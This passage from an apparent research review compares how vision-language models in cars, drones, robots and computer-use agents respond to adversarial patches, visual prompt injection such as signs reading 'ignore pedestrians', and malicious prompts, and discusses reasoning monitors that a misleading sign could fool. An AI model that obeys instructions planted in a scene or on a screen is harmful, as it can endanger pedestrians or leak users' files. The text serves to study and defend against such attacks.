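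The kind of failure can also change with the scene. With InternVL3-2B, missing boxes fell from 56.7% of pictures in the familiar sets to 4.6% in the Waymo set, while boxes in the wrong place rose from 1.0% to 29.5%. The model's total failure rate fell, but most of the remaining errors would be harder for a planner to detect.

### Why the results differ

The difference between borrowed and adaptive attacks probably explains much of the disagreement. *Adversarial Flow Matching for Imperceptible Attacks on End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Zeng, He and colleagues, 2026) tested both on two driving models. SimLingo is a VLA, while TransFuser combines camera and lidar data without a language model. The table shows how often digital noise added to the camera image caused a predicted collision, a departure from the road or a large deviation from the lane. All figures are for PGD, a standard attack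 method.

| Model under attack | Noise made on the same model | Noise made on the other model |
|---|---|---|
| SimLingo | 95–97% | 51% |
| TransFuser | 85–92% | 8% |

Testing only transferred noise would have made both models look much safer than they were. But the table doesn't show that VLAs are easier targets for transferred noise, because SimLingo may have been failing on many of those pictures anyway. Zeng and colleagues give no rates without noise for this test. All six of their methods scored between 45% and 51% when they transferred noise to SimLingo, though one had succeeded only 25% to 32% of the time with noise made on SimLingo itself.

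An attack built for one model can also fail on another for reasons unrelated to the language model. *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026) found that transfer between VLMs depended mainly on the image encoder. Attacks transferred well within a family of encoders and poorly between families, even when the VLMs shared a language model. The VLMs in the driving study may have resisted the older attacks because their encoders differed from those of the original targets.

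This kind of protection may not last. *One Attack to Fool Them All* (2026) argues that earlier attacks transferred poorly because they relied on a single representation in the source model's final layer, which fit them too closely to that model. It presents an attack that transfers better to leading multimodal models.

How easily a model can be attacked also depends on its task. A model that chooses among left, right and straight can misjudge a lane's position slightly and still answer correctly, but a model that draws a box has more ways to fail. When Liang and colleagues required 90% overlap instead of 50%, Qwen3-VL-2B's failure rate under attack rose from 20.1% to 95.6%. A robot that needs a precise position to grasp an object may be vulnerable even if its model always names the object correctly.

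MohajerAnsari and colleagues also fine-tuned larger models on pictures similar to the test pictures, whereas Liang and colleagues used small general models without fine-tuning. An experiment could settle the matter by giving both kinds of model the same task and training pictures, then attacking each model with a patch made for it and with patches made for the others.

### Whether older attacks become weaker

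Attacks made for conventional networks are often weaker against vision-language models, but they may regain their strength when adapted. For example, Sun and colleagues' attack, which used a screen on a moving car, worked as often against SimLingo as against an older driving model without a language model.

*RoboDriveVLM* (Liao, Qi and colleagues, 2025) tested driving models without an attacker, by adding simulated snow, fog, rain, darkness, glare and motion blur to recorded street scenes. On clear images, 0.13% of the paths predicted by UniAD, a conventional driving model, led to a collision, compared with 0.29% for the team's version of DriveVLM. Motion blur raised these rates to 1.18% for UniAD and 0.38% for DriveVLM.

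DriveVLM's stability may not come from better vision, because the model also received the car's path over the previous two seconds, which is often enough to predict the next few seconds fairly well. Another VLM-based system, OpenEMMA, received five seconds of speed and curvature. Its collision rate stayed between 0.53% and 0.58% in all weather and was never lower than DriveVLM's. A model that made little use of the camera would resist misleading images but also overlook real pedestrians.

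*Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) compared LLaVA with Llama 3.2 Vision and found that robustness to altered images did not always match accuracy on ordinary ones.

### Orders as a new kind of attack

Visual prompt injection has no equivalent in a conventional detector. If a person holds up a sign that reads "ignore pedestrians", a YOLO detector might box the person or the sign, but it cannot follow the instruction. A VLM can both recognise objects and follow written instructions, so attackers can target it with optimised patterns and with written language.

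Liao and colleagues also altered the text prompts of the VLM-based systems. Before the team added its defence, malicious prompts made these systems produce unusable paths in 673 to 2,916 of 5,689 frames (about 12% to 51%). Randomly deleting words from the prompt raised one model's collision rate from 0.18% to 1.10%. UniAD has no text prompt, so neither problem affects it.

Exploiting this weakness takes more access than putting up a roadside sign. Someone who can rewrite a car's internal prompt has probably already broken into its software and may have easier ways to cause harm. Text in the scene is more worrying because an attacker can place it there without that access.

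### How far an error travels

The effect of an error depends more on the rest of the system than on the model. *Attacking Autonomous Driving Agents with Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025) tested attacks on complete driving systems in the CARLA simulator. In one case, an altered image made the model predict a left turn, but the system's GPS-based rules kept the car from turning. The attack would have counted as successful in a test of the model alone.

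Without such a correction, errors can accumulate. Zeng and colleagues ran SimLingo in closed loop on ten routes and altered one camera frame in every ten. SimLingo completed 100% of the route distance without the attack and 23% with PGD noise. They did not run TransFuser in closed loop, so it's unclear whether errors accumulate more in a VLA than in a conventional model.

A VLM's errors can have wider effects when engineers give it more authority. An error in a sign detector can make a car stop or speed up, whereas a computer-use agent that follows instructions in a single pop-up can send a private file to a stranger. The agent has this authority because of the product's design, although the VLM's general ability makes that design possible.

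The next table sets the six cases against these questions.

| Case | Are older attacks weaker? | Is there a new kind of attack? | Does an error reach further? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Production cars | Unknown: no tested car was known to use a VLM | Not tested | Unknown: older systems already act on false signs |
| Household robot with CLIP | Not compared | Yes: a printed word caused 40 wrong picks in 59 runs, against none without it | The wrong name stays in the map, as another detector's error could |
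| Signs for drones and vehicles | Not compared | Yes: GPT-4o chose the wrong roof in 71% of pictures, against 0% without a sign | Yes in simulation: the drone flew to the wrong roof in 92% of runs, against none without a sign |
| Roadside patches | Not compared in the Clemson tests | No: the patches contain no orders | Unclear: the tests measured advice, not movement |
| Robot arms | No conventional controller for comparison | Little evidence that the patches work through meaning | Outputs are already movements, but no study measured complete tasks chosen by the attacker |
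| Computer-use agents | Not compared | Yes: agents obeyed orders on the screen | Yes: some completed whole malicious tasks |

The column on older attacks is almost empty because the case studies rarely tested a conventional system alongside the VLM. They provide good evidence of new attacks, but they can't show whether switching to a VLM made adversarial patches more or less effective.

Some of the robot-arm failures also reflect a general sensitivity to strange objects. Liu and colleagues optimised their patch on the model FastWAM, which completed 95.5% of its tasks with no patch, 62.3% with a random pattern and 32.5% with the optimised patch. More than half of the total drop therefore occurred with the random pattern alone.

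The answers also have to be combined, because an attacker can choose among methods. If method $a$ misleads the model with probability $s_a$ and that error causes harm with probability $r_a$, a well-informed attacker will choose the method with the highest product:

$$\max_a \; s_a r_a$$

In a hypothetical example, a patch misleads a detector 60% of the time and a written order never does. A VLM replaces the detector, and the patch now works 20% of the time but a written order works 50% of the time. An attacker who has only the patch succeeds a third as often as before, but the success rate of one who can choose either method falls only from 60% to 50%. If half of the detector's errors cause harm but 80% of the VLM's do, the second attacker's chance of causing harm rises from 30% to 40%.

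### Knowledge of the world against obedience to text

The best argument that VLMs make perception harder to attack is that they have learned what usually belongs in a scene, so they can recognize that a stop sign in an advertisement is only a picture. An attacker would then have to make the whole scene plausible, which is harder than altering one object.

*Correcting Autonomous Driving Object Detection Misclassifications with Automated Commonsense Reasoning* (Kimbrell, Wang and colleagues, 2026) provides some support for this idea. The system it describes used automated commonsense reasoning, rather than a VLM, to correct misread traffic lights and detect obstacles that a car's vision model had missed. However, it was tested on abnormal road situations, not attacks. To save computation, the researchers propose using the reasoning only when the vision model is uncertain. Adversarial patches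 could avoid triggering it, because they can make a model confidently wrong, as Brown and colleagues' "toaster" sticker did.

Some evidence suggests that language can also help during training. In *Distilling Vision-Language Models for Robust Traffic Sign Perception in Autonomous Vehicles*, MohajerAnsari, Salarpour and Pesé (2026) used a VLM to describe each type of road sign, and trained ordinary sign classifiers to match their image representations to these descriptions. Accuracy under shadow attacks rose by up to 12.5 points. When they trained one of the classifiers with irrelevant text instead, its accuracy was 6.4 points lower than with normal training, so the content of the descriptions apparently mattered.

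The finished classifiers contain no language model, so they cannot follow an order written on a sign. This approach is attractive because it gains some of the benefit without the new weakness, but such a classifier still can't interpret an unfamiliar temporary sign. The evidence is limited. The researchers describe their attacks as "inherently transfer-based" and leave adaptive attacks to future work. Their figures imply that all four types of classifier reached 99.99% accuracy on ordinary German signs, which is surprisingly uniform. In a small test with printed patches on a real sign, correct answers rose from 6 to 12 out of 16.

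The argument against VLMs is that their ability to understand a scene also lets them follow text in it. A model's knowledge does not protect it if it gives too much weight to that text, as GPT-4o did in the CHAI test with the robotic car.

These arguments mostly concern different attacks. Broad knowledge should help a model reject a stop sign in a strange place, but it should help much less against a false detour sign at roadworks, where both the sign and its message are plausible. Better knowledge could even make a carefully written false sign more effective, if it helps the model interpret the instruction correctly.

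### A VLM as a second opinion

MohajerAnsari and colleagues propose that a car run a VLM and a conventional detector in parallel and send both outputs to the planner, but they did not test this arrangement. It would force an attacker to mislead two different models.

The planner would still need a rule for disagreements between the VLM and the detector. If it always followed the VLM, the detector would never change the answer. A disagreement is useful mainly as a reason to check another source, such as a map.

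Disagreements would also be common without an attack. The YOLOv5 classifier misread 5.1% of ordinary signs, and NVILA-8B, the best of the fine-tuned VLMs on them, misread 1.0%. If their errors were independent, they would disagree on about 6% of ordinary signs. Under the shadow attack, they would disagree on about 46% of signs and both be wrong on another 6%. If one sign in 100,000 were malicious, there would be about 13,000 false alarms for every attack that caused a disagreement. Comparing several frames would remove only some of these alarms.

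Speed is becoming less of an obstacle to using these models in cars. LLaVA-7B took 851 milliseconds per answer on a powerful server processor, and a car at 50 km/h travels about 12 metres in that time. NVILA took 80 milliseconds, or about one metre, which is within the 100 milliseconds that MohajerAnsari and colleagues give as the usual limit for perception. A processor in a car would probably be slower. When they compressed LLaVA-7B to use less memory, its response time unexpectedly rose to between 2 and 12 seconds.

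The VLM can also be wrong without an attacker. *BetterCheck* (Mahawatta Dona, Cabrero-Daniel and colleagues, 2025) tested three VLMs on Waymo street scenes because hallucinations could make a car slow down needlessly or make a disastrous decision. *Towards Systematic Qualification of Vision-Language Models for Automotive Perception Systems* (2026) found that VLM-based perception could behave inconsistently, and argues that measures against hallucination are not enough on their own to make it trustworthy.

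Another option is to compare a driving model's written reasoning with its planned path. *Drive the Thoughts* (2026) tested several monitors that do this. The strongest gave its judge extra information about the car's position relative to the lanes, but false alarms were common and some unsafe paths matched the reasoning. A sign that misleads the model before it writes its reasoning could make the reasoning and the path wrong in the same way, so that they still match.

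As with instructions on signs, a VLM used as a second check is probably safest if it can make the car more cautious but can't cancel a warning from another sensor. The car would then brake unnecessarily more often, which is itself dangerous on a fast road.
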